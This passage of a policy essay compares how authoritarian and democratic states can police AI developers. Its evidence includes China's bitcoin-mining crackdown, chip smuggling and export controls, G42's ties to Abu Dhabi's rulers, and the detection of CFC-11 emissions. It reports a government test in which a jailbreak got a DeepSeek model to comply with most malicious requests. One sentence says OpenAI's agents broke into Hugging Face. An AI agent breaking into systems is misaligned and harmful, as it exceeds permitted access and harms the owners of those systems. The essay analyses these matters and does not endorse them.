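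Chinese commentators distrust America in much the same way. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, Qi (2026) quotes Chinese experts who dismiss American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. One predicted that no American company would slow down. Each country can therefore justify being lenient with its own firms by saying that the other is lenient too.

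### Correcting a lenient government

Elections are an unreliable remedy. German voters could not punish leniency towards Volkswagen before they knew of the cheating, and afterwards the main parties still supported the car industry. An election can also make policy more lenient. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results, and President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. Democracies can reverse their rules too, though companies at least know when the next election is.

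Courts have done more, because outsiders can use them to challenge the regulator itself. The German authority approved a software update for Volkswagen's cars that still reduced pollution controls at some temperatures. An environmental group sued. The case took years, but the EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that the group had the right to sue, and a German court found the approval unlawful in 2023. Zhang points out that Western agencies face much tougher judicial review than Chinese ones when they pursue large technology companies. That review would have made a crackdown like China's very difficult. It protects companies from arbitrary punishment but also slows justified action.

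The Chinese leadership can correct its own leniency faster than any court could, as it did with Ant, but only when it wants to. The stricter protection for children in the companion rules suggests that the leadership responds to some public worries.

A foreign regulator can expose a company from either kind of state if the company sells its products abroad. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. But a foreign discovery has less effect at home if people there cannot act on it. After the American tests, German newspapers investigated, car owners sued and prosecutors brought charges. China's leadership could prevent such investigations, lawsuits and prosecutions.

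Foreign testers would also have much more trouble getting access to a laboratory's internal model than the West Virginia researchers had getting a Volkswagen.

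## Enforcing limits on computing hardware

Officials could avoid some of the difficulty of testing secret models by limiting the hardware that companies need to train them. Suppose an agreement banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job achieves perhaps 40% of that. Finishing such a run in three months would take about 32,000 H100s. The chips alone would cost roughly $1 billion, and with cooling they would draw about 45 megawatts. An inspector can count the chips and a power company can measure the electricity, even if neither can judge what the finished model can do.

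No government has yet enforced such a cap. The nearest precedents are China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining, its recent instructions to companies about Nvidia chips, and American controls on chip exports.

### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run computers that guess at a mathematical puzzle, and the first to find an answer earns new bitcoin. Most use machines built only for this task, and these machines consume a lot of electricity. In September 2019, about three-quarters of the world's bitcoin mining took place in China, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021).

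In May 2021 China's State Council called digital currency mining a financial risk that needed closer monitoring, according to CoinGeek's *China digital currency mining crackdown continues*. Provinces then issued their own orders. Qinghai, Yunnan and Inner Mongolia acted before Sichuan, which had attracted miners with cheap hydropower, according to China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021).

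In Sichuan's order of 18 June, officials used the electricity system to shut down miners. According to the South China Morning Post, which obtained the notice, the state-owned utility State Grid had to close 26 suspected mining companies within two days. The provincial branch of the economic planning agency would supervise, track electricity use and report daily. Power suppliers also had to investigate their other customers, cut off any miners and report back by 25 June. City governments had to complete their own inspections by the same date, according to CoinDesk's *Sichuan becomes latest Chinese province to order bitcoin miner shutdown*. A former miner told AFP that working groups had come to check that the machines were gone (Hong Kong Free Press, *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining*, 2021).

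The 26 companies were easy to find because they had cooperated with the government. They had registered and moved into designated industrial zones, according to The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply*. Smaller mines that bought electricity privately from small power plants did not appear in State Grid's records. The first wave therefore hit the most open companies hardest, which gave the others a reason to stay hidden.

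In September, the planning agency, the central bank and nine other authorities then issued a national notice that banned new mines and forbade power companies to supply miners, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). The notice also included the ban on new mines in assessments of how well local governments saved energy, which gave officials a career reason to enforce it.

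Inspectors in Zhejiang and Jiangsu soon found hundreds of miners using electricity at public institutions, according to Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021). Bloomberg's *China warns state firms on crypto mining, mulls punitive steps* (2021) reported that in November the Party expelled Xiao Yi, a former Jiangxi official, for offences that included taking bribes and supporting mining companies. He later received a life sentence. Electricity records are good evidence only if the people who keep them are honest, and Chinese investigators said that Xiao had told city departments to falsify reports and reclassify electricity use to hide a mine.

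By 2022 officials were also making data centres responsible for their customers. Shanghai's economy and information technology commission told operators to search their own premises, stop any mining by users and sign a pledge. Those who broke it would face higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record.

### How much mining came back

The best-known figures come from the University of Cambridge. Miners usually join pools, which combine their machines' work and share the rewards. A pool can see each member's IP address, which normally indicates a location. Several pools send the university totals by country, but not the addresses. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* puts the participating pools' share of world mining at between 32% and 38%, and researchers assume that the rest is spread across countries in the same proportions.

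The Cambridge series ends in January 2022. For later dates, the table uses Hashrate Index, run by the mining services company Luxor. The index combines pool data with information on machine sales and software.

| Date | China's share of world bitcoin mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| June 2021 | 34.3% |
| July and August 2021 | about 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |
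| Late 2025 | 14.1% |
| June 2026 | 12.2% |

The fall to zero and the sudden return are both misleading. A miner in Sichuan who connects through a server in Germany appears to the pool to be in Germany. In August 2021 Germany and Ireland together had 9.2% of the world's recorded mining, although Rauchs knew of little or no evidence that mining there had grown. By January their share had fallen to 5.0%. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) doubts that anyone could have built so many hidden mines in China in one month. More probably, many miners had kept working through the summer behind foreign addresses, then felt safe enough to use Chinese ones. They also had a financial reason to switch back, since a distant server delays their answers and loses them some rewards.

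The initial shutdown was real, however. Anyone can estimate the world's total mining from how quickly the network solves its puzzles, regardless of where miners claim to be. That total fell by 38% in June 2021, roughly China's share before the crackdown, so most Chinese miners must have switched off their machines within a few weeks. The total was already recovering in July and August, but it can't show how many miners restarted in China, because machines shipped abroad were restarting too.

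Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) gives the latest estimate for China, 115 exahashes (115 billion billion guesses) per second. The Cambridge figures imply about 40 exahashes per second in January 2022, seven months after the ban, so Chinese miners' computing power has nearly tripled since then. China's share has fallen over that period only because mining elsewhere grew faster. Chinese miners' electricity use has grown much less than their computing power because newer machines are more efficient. Other estimates are higher. The data firm CryptoQuant put China's share at 15–20% in late 2025, according to Channels TV's *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds* (2025).

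A later inspection in Xinjiang, a region with plentiful coal power, suggests how such a large industry survived. *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (Harper, 2025) cited industry sources who said in December 2025 that a central government inspection was taking about 100 exahashes offline. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) put the loss at about 20 exahashes. The smaller figure fits better with Luxor's national estimates, which fell from 145 to 120 exahashes between late 2025 and March 2026.

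Even 20 exahashes would take typical machines about 400 megawatts, nearly nine times as much as the training run in the example. The miners presumably spread this load over many sites, but local power companies could hardly have missed all of it. Miners were using cheap electricity and spare space from a data-centre boom in energy-rich provinces, according to a Reuters story carried by GulfBase (2025). Somebody was selling them that electricity, so local tolerance probably explains more of the revival than technical concealment.

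### Beijing's instructions on Nvidia chips

Since 2025 Chinese officials have also tried to control which AI chips companies buy, mainly to reduce dependence on American suppliers and help Chinese ones. How well companies comply is therefore evidence about the state's power over hardware, but not about its commitment to safety.

In July 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for China, after blocking them in April. On 31 July the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip. Bloomberg reported in August that Chinese officials were urging companies to avoid it, especially for government work. In September, according to the Financial Times, the CAC told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. In November, Reuters reported that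 officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips and to remove foreign ones from projects less than 30% complete.

Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter to October. The fall is weak evidence that Chinese companies obeyed their government, because the United States blocked sales of the chip for part of the intervening period and was slow to grant licences afterwards. The RTX Pro 6000D is a somewhat better test because it needed no American licence. But Reuters had reported just before the CAC's instruction that large Chinese companies showed little interest in the chip, which they thought too expensive for its performance, so some of those that obeyed may not have wanted it anyway.

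Chinese companies did want the much more powerful H200. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to allow its sale to China, and Reuters reported that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million for 2026. In January 2026 Chinese customs told its agents that the chip was not permitted, and officials told companies to buy it only when necessary. Washington had approved the sale and companies wanted the chip, so the obstacle was the Chinese authorities' own restrictions.

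Beijing made exceptions within weeks. According to Reuters, it approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and gave DeepSeek conditional approval. In late February Nvidia said it had still earned nothing from H200 sales to China and did not know whether Beijing would let the chips in. American licence conditions may have caused part of the delay in sales.

The episode is good evidence that Beijing can hold back open purchases by its largest companies. It has few buyers to instruct, and customs can stop shipments at the port. But the exceptions went to the companies that a cap on training would need to restrain. The evidence also comes mostly from anonymous sources, because Beijing published no general rule against which outsiders could check the companies' conduct.

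Smuggled chips are a harder test of Chinese customs. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that officers at major ports had begun to look for advanced chips exported in breach of American rules, after doing little about them before. Four months later an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its newest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States did not allow China to buy. If that is true, Chinese officials either missed a large number of smuggled chips or let one of the country's best laboratories keep them.

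### American export controls

The United States has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department has a harder task than Sichuan's officials had, because it must track chips through countries where American police have no authority. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted that a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

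The think tank estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all H100s in one place, they would be enough for four of the three-month training runs at once. The range is wide because people outside the trade know so little about it. The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its rules in spring 2025.

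Prosecutors have won some cases. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export chips worth at least $160 million. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for an invented brand. At about $30,000 a chip, the scheme involved some 5,000 chips, less than 4% of the middle estimate for 2024.

A much larger case followed in March 2026, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other people. They allege that the three sold about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which sent many of them on to China. The defendants allegedly set up thousands of dummy servers so that inspectors would think the real ones were still there. If the allegation is true, counting machines in a warehouse is less reliable than it sounds, unless inspectors also switch them on or check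 their identity electronically.

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips. He had not previously acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were reaching China this way, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). His admission did not include an estimate of how much smuggling takes place.

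The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also complained that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Congress wrote the export laws mainly for goods that cross a border, and until at least early 2026 those laws did not restrict most renting of chips abroad. A Chinese company could therefore get the computing power without smuggling anything.

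Senators from both parties criticised the government as well as the company. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why officials had let Nvidia endanger national security for profit. The committee authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. It did so under a chairman from President Trump's party, although Trump had publicly supported Huang and the White House might therefore have preferred less attention to the matter.

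American officials have had trouble even counting power-hungry computers at home, whereas the Chinese province of Sichuan gave its power companies one week to find their bitcoin miners. In early 2024 the Energy Information Administration, the US government's energy statistics office, ordered bitcoin miners to report their electricity use. A mining company and an industry group sued, arguing that the agency had skipped the normal public consultation. A judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey, and within weeks the agency dropped it and agreed to destroy the answers it had already received. The agency could still have proposed a new survey and held a consultation.

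### From bitcoin mines to training runs

Frontier training is harder to hide than mining. One person can profit from a single mining machine, whereas a frontier laboratory needs thousands of AI chips, fast connections between them and specialists to run them. There are also few frontier developers and few companies that can make the chips. Mining operations are easier to move, too. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin Mining Map* recorded that, before the ban, Chinese miners moved each year to find cheap power, from coal regions such as Xinjiang in the dry season to Sichuan, with its hydropower, in the wet season. A company would find it much harder to move 32,000 connected AI chips before an inspection.

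A company could make the training run less conspicuous by taking longer. Spread over a year, the example run would need only about 8,000 H100s and 11 megawatts, which an ordinary commercial data centre might use. The delay would be a disadvantage in a fast-moving industry, but a company might accept it if competitors were obeying the cap.

A forbidden training run would be much harder to identify than cryptocurrency mining. Huanqiu, a Chinese state-run news site, reported that some miners had pretended to run cloud computing businesses or data centres. An inspector on site could tell the difference, because mining machines have no other use. A forbidden training run would take place in a real data centre, on chips that may also be used lawfully to answer customers' questions. The electricity meter would show that the chips were busy, but inspectors would need records of the computing work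 to learn what the chips were computing. AI training also has no equivalent of the bitcoin network's public total, which showed the size of the 2021 shutdown even when miners hid their locations.

The state would also have more to lose from enforcing limits on AI than from banning mining. At the prices Philpot gives, all the mining in China earns about $1.3 billion a year before costs, and the planning agency said in its notice that mining contributed little to the economy. Beijing gave up little by banning it, yet much of the industry returned. A frontier model may be worth far more to a single company. Officials who tolerated illegal mines for the electricity sales would have a stronger reason to tolerate a secret training run.

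Finally, China could count the ban as a success when miners moved abroad, since it had wanted to save energy and reduce financial risk at home. By the end of 2021, world mining had almost fully recovered, and the United States had taken the lead. A cap on AI training would fail if companies moved their work abroad, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when trained in Malaysia. Beijing would have to find out what its companies were renting there, without State Grid's meters or any power to cut off the electricity.

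## Other authoritarian states and comparisons across countries

China has a huge home market, a capable bureaucracy and several companies that train frontier models. Most authoritarian governments have none of these. If authoritarian states in general police their AI firms more reliably than democracies do, this should also be true where rulers face as little opposition as China's but have different resources. The United Arab Emirates has money and imported chips, Russia has a state-owned AI developer well behind the frontier, and Vietnam mostly regulates products made abroad.

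### G42 and its chairman

The Emirates are a federation of seven monarchies. Their president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, is the ruler of Abu Dhabi. His brother Sheikh Tahnoon is deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and national security adviser, according to The National's *President Sheikh Mohamed reconstitutes Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* (2025). Tahnoon also chairs G42, the country's leading AI company, which builds data centres and develops models.

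The council in that headline makes AI policy for Abu Dhabi. The Abu Dhabi Media Office says it drives AI regulation in the emirate and also leads funding, investment and research. Tahnoon chairs the council, and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, is a member. The president set up the council in January 2024, and two months later it created an investment company, MGX, with G42 as a founding partner, according to the UAE Embassy's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

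This gives the state more control over G42 than Beijing has over ByteDance through a 1% shareholding and a Party committee. Tahnoon could tell Peng at a board meeting to stop training a model, and he could ask for any test result. But nobody on the council has an obvious reason to give an order that G42's owners would dislike.

Fines would also be nearly useless. Suppose the ruling family and its state funds owned 80% of a company and the government fined it $100 million. They would lose $80 million as shareholders and collect $100 million as the government, so only the outside investors would be worse off. Closing the company would hurt the ruling family, which is a reason to expect the government not to do it.

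G42 published its own safety framework for frontier models in February 2025, with a governance board to oversee models' compliance and respond to incidents. Aletihad, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, named four board members, all of them G42 staff, including its general counsel, Martin Edelman. In the framework, G42 also promises independent audits, which could be a real check if the auditors published their findings.

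### The American conditions

Outside pressure on G42 has come mainly from Washington, because the company needs American chips. American officials worried for years that G42 was passing technology to China. According to a Financial Times report that Middle East Eye summarised, US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 technology had reached Huawei and helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles.

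G42 later announced that it was cutting ties with its Chinese suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," Peng told the Financial Times. Microsoft invested in the company in April 2024, and a White House adviser praised the deal for pushing out Huawei, as Fortune (2024) reported. The US government had got a foreign company to change its suppliers without legal authority over most of its business. But the break may have been incomplete. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* cites press reports suggesting that G42 obscured its remaining links by moving its Chinese holdings to a new investment firm.

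In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Each chip is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so 35,000 of them could finish the 10²⁶-operation training run in the earlier example in about five weeks. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and left its Bureau of Industry and Security to monitor compliance, but it did not list the requirements. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the department to publish them.

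The best public description of the safeguards comes from G42 itself. The company keeps the chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, where it limits access, screens staff and logs activity. In February 2026 it announced plans to verify the chips' location continuously and to track cryptographically how customers use them. An inspector could use such records to spot a forbidden training run. But G42 would produce them, and the Senate Democrats object that this lets the company help define the standards for its own access to chips. American officials have at least looked at the system. After a meeting in March, the State Department acknowledged G42's progress and made further chips conditional on "demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

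The first advanced chips arrived in May 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. In July, Washington stopped requiring G42 to get a licence for them. The new rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), also exempts G42's subsidiary Core42, Emirati government agencies, and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI. Other state-owned Emirati companies still need a licence unless Washington approves them.

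General bans on dangerous uses and users still apply, and the Bureau of Industry and Security keeps an export control officer in the country. But officials can no longer routinely ask questions before each shipment. The bureau expects the rule, across all the goods it covers, to save about 50 licence applications a year and $950 in paperwork.

The rule's automatic expiry date is well designed for policing. G42 and Core42 will lose their permission on 6 April 2027 if American officials do nothing. Officials who want to punish a favoured company normally have to confront it, but here the company has to reapply. Unfortunately, the main way to avoid reapplying is to become a US company, which has little to do with safety. Five days after the rule took effect, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering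 selling some shares to American investors.

### Who checks the checker

The US government has its own conflicts of interest. The Senate Democrats cite reports that, four days before President Trump's inauguration, Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, in a $500 million deal. Peng and Edelman then joined its board. MGX later used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the exchange Binance. The July rule provides for favourable review of MGX's own chip applications, and Senator Warren called for the Commerce Secretary to testify about the rule, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

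The Democrats' report is a partisan document, and the sequence of events does not prove that the payments bought the policy. The American government had other motives, because the Emirates had become more important to its strategy towards Iran and the rule created sales for American technology companies, as Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. Still, if the Emirati regulator shares its leadership with the company, and the American one answers to a president whose family does business with that leadership, neither is a very convincing regulator. The difference is that senators could investigate the American side and publish what they found.

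The conditions are also narrow. They are meant to keep chips and American technology away from China, so G42 could follow them fully while training a dangerous model for an approved customer. American leverage is greatest before delivery, since Washington can refuse to sell the next chips but would struggle to recover those already in Abu Dhabi.

### Russia

The Russian state owns just over half of Sber, the bank that develops the chatbot GigaChat. Sber also led the drafting of the national AI strategy that President Putin signed in 2019, so here too a company helped write policy for its own industry. The Dutch parent company of Yandex, Russia's other leading developer, sold the business to a group of Russian investors in 2024. The state can surely compel both companies, but neither has a model near the frontier, so Russia has not had to choose between restraining a world-leading laboratory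 and benefiting from it.

Russia is more useful as evidence on state capacity. In April 2018 its communications regulator tried to block the messaging service Telegram, which had refused to hand over encryption keys. The regulator blocked millions of internet addresses belonging to Amazon and Google, which disrupted unrelated businesses, but Telegram kept working for most users. The regulator gave up in 2020. A 2019 law had required network operators to install state-controlled filtering equipment, which officials used to slow down Twitter in 2021. Russia was authoritarian throughout, and the main improvement was in its equipment.

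### Vietnam

Vietnam is a one-party state, but its AI law, which took effect on 1 March 2026, resembles the EU's rules more than China's. Companies classify their own systems as high, medium or low risk and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology before a high- or medium-risk system is used. Some high-risk systems also need an outside assessment. Foreign companies that supply high-risk systems must have a contact point in the country. South Korea, a democracy whose AI law took effect five weeks earlier, also requires large foreign developers to name a local representative.

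There is little enforcement of Vietnam's AI rules to judge yet, since most systems already in use have until March 2027 to comply, and those in health, education and finance have until September 2027. Vietnam's treatment of social media is better evidence of its power over foreign companies. In early 2020, state-owned telecoms companies took Facebook's local servers offline for about seven weeks, according to Reuters. The service became so slow that it was sometimes unusable, and Facebook agreed to restrict many more posts that the government considered hostile to the state.

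Vietnam has an advantage over China here, because no mayor or minister depends on Facebook's success. But the method would work much better for content rules than for capability rules. Facebook could hide a post only in Vietnam, but a developer generally trains one model for the whole world, so a Vietnamese limit on training would affect its sales everywhere. In an invented example, a developer that earns $50 million a year in Vietnam would pay $5 million for a local filter, but it would leave the country before accepting a limit that cost it $1 billion worldwide. Vietnam could then block the product, but the company would go on training the model abroad.

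### Comparing many countries

Political scientists have tried to measure whether authoritarian states are more capable than democracies in general. In a 2008 study of more than a hundred countries, Hanna Bäck and Axel Hadenius compared ratings of democracy with experts' ratings of corruption and the quality of the bureaucracy. They found a J-shaped curve, in which strongly authoritarian states had somewhat more administrative capacity than partly democratic ones, but established democracies had the most. A comparison between autocracies and democracies can therefore favor either, depending on how many partly democratic countries the researcher counts as democracies.

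A state with the capacity to police its AI firms will not necessarily use it. Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer (2009) examined climate policy in 185 countries between 1990 and 2004. Democracies made stronger political commitments, such as ratifying treaties and reporting on time, but the effect of democracy on emissions was ambiguous. A government that readily signs an AI agreement might likewise do little to change what its companies build.

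The Covid pandemic offered a rare chance to compare how people responded when many governments issued similar orders within a few weeks. In *Democracy, Culture, and Contagion* (2020), Carl Benedikt Frey, Chinchih Chen and Giorgio Presidente combined a daily index of how strict official restrictions were with Google's mobile phone data on how much people moved around, covering over a hundred countries.

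Autocracies imposed stricter lockdowns and relied more on contact tracing. But at the same level of strictness, movement fell about 20% more in democracies. The estimate implies that rules that reduced movement by 30% in an autocracy would reduce it by about 36% in a democracy. Movement also fell more in countries whose cultures put more weight on obedience and the group, so regime type was not the only factor.

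The study is good evidence against the assumption that strict rules from a powerful government produce the most obedience. It is weaker evidence that democracies enforce rules better. Richer countries are more often democratic, and their people can more easily work from home. Many people also stayed in because they were afraid of the virus. In the United States, Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson estimated that visits to businesses fell by 60% and that legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of the fall. The index also recorded the rules that governments announced, not how hard the police enforced them, and Google's data did not cover China.

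### From lockdowns to laboratories

A family that obeys a lockdown protects itself, while a frontier laboratory that obeys a limit on training gives up money and may fall behind a competitor. The police cannot watch millions of households, so a lockdown depends on trust and voluntary cooperation, which may favour democracies. A regulator has to watch only a few laboratories, each with a known address and a chief executive it can summon, which may favour an authoritarian state, provided its leaders want the limit obeyed. But laboratories also have lawyers, lobbyists and secrets that most households lack, which may make them harder to police.

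Researchers cannot yet make a direct statistical comparison of how states police frontier developers. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index counted 40 notable new models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from Europe, and most of those were probably not frontier models. China is the only authoritarian state with several developers near the frontier. With only one such country, nobody can separate the effect of authoritarian rule from the effects of China's size, wealth, bureaucracy and rivalry with the United States. Adding the Emirates would help only a little, because G42's access to chips depends on American policy.

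Outside China, the best-supported part of the claim is that rulers can compel a domestic company when they want to. In Abu Dhabi they hardly need a regulator to do it. Control over foreign companies is less consistent, and Russia's failure against Telegram shows that it takes technical capacity as well as a willingness to use force. Authoritarian states do not always require inspection before launch, as Vietnam chose to let companies classify themselves.

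There is much less support for the idea that authoritarian states enforce their rules consistently. There is no published case of the Emirates punishing G42, or Russia punishing Sber, over the safety of an AI model. Either government may have dealt with problems privately or found none. But the closer a company is to its country's rulers, the more its compliance depends on what they want from it. G42's best-documented change of conduct, its break with Chinese suppliers, came after pressure from the United States.

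## What outsiders can confirm

If the Emirati government quietly ordered G42 to stop training a dangerous model, officials in Washington might never learn of it. A government can enforce a rule and still be unable to prove that it has. That inability weakens an international agreement, because a country that can't tell whether its rival is complying has a strong reason to stop complying itself.

### Why a quiet year proves little

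Outsiders often have to judge a country's compliance from the absence of bad news. How much they can learn from this depends on whether bad news would have reached them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a foreign government thinks another country's laboratories are equally likely to be obeying a limit or breaking it. If the country has a free press and independent courts, a breach has a 60% chance of becoming public within a year. If the state controls both, the chance is 10%. After a year without a scandal, the probability that the laboratories are obeying is

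0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 71%

in the open country, but only

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 53%

in the closed one. After three quiet years, the figures are about 94% and 58%. The laboratories in both countries may have obeyed perfectly throughout.

Censorship makes it hard for even an honest government to convince outsiders that its inspection results are true, because a dishonest government could publish the same results and nobody at home could safely contradict them. China's public lists of filed AI services, for example, would look the same whether officials had tested the models thoroughly or barely at all.

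The open country's advantage depends on breaches becoming public there. If its companies could also keep a training run secret, three years without a reported breach would be weak evidence that they had complied.

### Growth figures and night lights

Economic statistics give a rough idea of how much governments exaggerate when few people can contradict them. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared the economic growth that governments reported with the growth in night-time light that satellites recorded. Places tend to become brighter as their economies grow, and the light would be hard to fake.

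The study covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and used ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation that grades political freedom. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more economic growth than democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstated yearly growth by about 35%, so true growth of 2% would be reported as 2.7%. At those rates, an economy that grew by 52% over 21 years would appear to have grown by 75%.

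The gap remained after Martinez allowed for economic structure and level of development. It was also larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced weaker constraints. Growth may produce less light in autocracies, perhaps because they have different industries, but that pattern is hard to explain by industry alone.

Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy in a 2022 interview that autocracies avoided inflating trade figures, which other countries can check against their own records. The exaggeration was concentrated in public investment and government spending, which nobody else records. Correcting the figures raised the number of democracies among the world's 20 fastest-growing economies from five to ten.

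The 35% is an average, so it doesn't measure how much any one government exaggerates, and growth figures are not enforcement records. The pattern is still useful for AI. Foreigners can check a claim about how a public chatbot behaves, much as they can check a trade figure. A claim that no company is secretly training a forbidden model is more like a figure for public investment, which is harder for them to check.

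### How foreign scientists found a banned gas

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. It destroys the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, required countries to end almost all production by 2010. China reported stopping in 2007. Old foam and refrigerators still leak the gas, so scientists expected emissions to decline slowly.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual global emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, after 2012. Their evidence suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia, but they could not identify the country.

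Matthew Rigby and colleagues did so the following year, using air-monitoring stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. The stations recorded sharp peaks in CFC-11 when the wind came from certain directions. The researchers used weather data to trace the air back, then worked out which emissions would best explain the peaks. They found that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That increase accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. Much of the world had no suitable station nearby, so they could not locate the rest.

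Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had got 18 Chinese foam companies in ten provinces to admit using the gas. Chinese officials inspected more than a thousand companies in 2018 and reported finding it at about ten. The counts are not comparable, because the campaigners had looked for likely offenders and the officials arrived after the publicity. But anyone with only the official count would have thought the problem was tiny.

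Officials also shut illegal factories, and in 2020 a court in Zhejiang sentenced a company's head to prison. Measurements from the air stations confirmed that emissions had fallen. In 2021 Montzka and colleagues reported that global emissions had dropped by 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, between 2018 and 2019. Sunyoung Park and colleagues put eastern China's emissions at 5,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 tonnes below the 2014–2017 level and below the 7,200 tonnes a year of 2008–2012.

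Chinese authorities had therefore missed or tolerated a large industrial breach for about five years, but they were able to stop most of it quickly once outsiders measured it. Measurements from the same stations that exposed the breach were then better proof of Beijing's success than any official statement could have been.

Foreign pressure may not fully explain the fall in CFC-11 emissions. Park and colleagues found that emissions of two related chemicals had fallen a year or two earlier, which suggests that illegal production was already declining in 2017–2018. Beijing's environmental inspectors were touring the provinces in 2017, so domestic enforcement may have started the decline before the first *Nature* paper appeared.

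### Does AI leave a trace?

Foreign scientists could measure China's CFC-11 emissions without permission because the gas drifted out of the country, but an unreleased AI model stays on its developer's servers. Satellites can photograph a new data centre and its cooling equipment, and the research group Epoch AI combines such images with public permits to estimate how much power large sites use. However, neither photographs nor electricity meters can show what the chips are computing.

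Released models are much easier to examine, especially if anyone can download the weights. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards. The American models it tested complied with 8%. An American agency has some interest in making Chinese models look bad, but researchers elsewhere can run similar tests.

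A released model's performance is poor evidence of how its developer trained it. Suppose training is capped at a certain amount of computing power, and a laboratory releases a model as good as one that needed three times that amount a year earlier. The laboratory might have exceeded the cap, or its methods might have become three times as efficient. It might also have trained its model on the answers of a better one, a practice called distillation.

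In September 2026, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil Claude and GPT, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said many companies use distillation. If distillation is common, outsiders will find it even harder to infer from a model's abilities that its developer broke a computing limit.

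Outsiders may also discover a hidden model when it does damage. Hugging Face, for example, noticed OpenAI's agents only after they had broken in.

### Inspectors in China's nuclear plants

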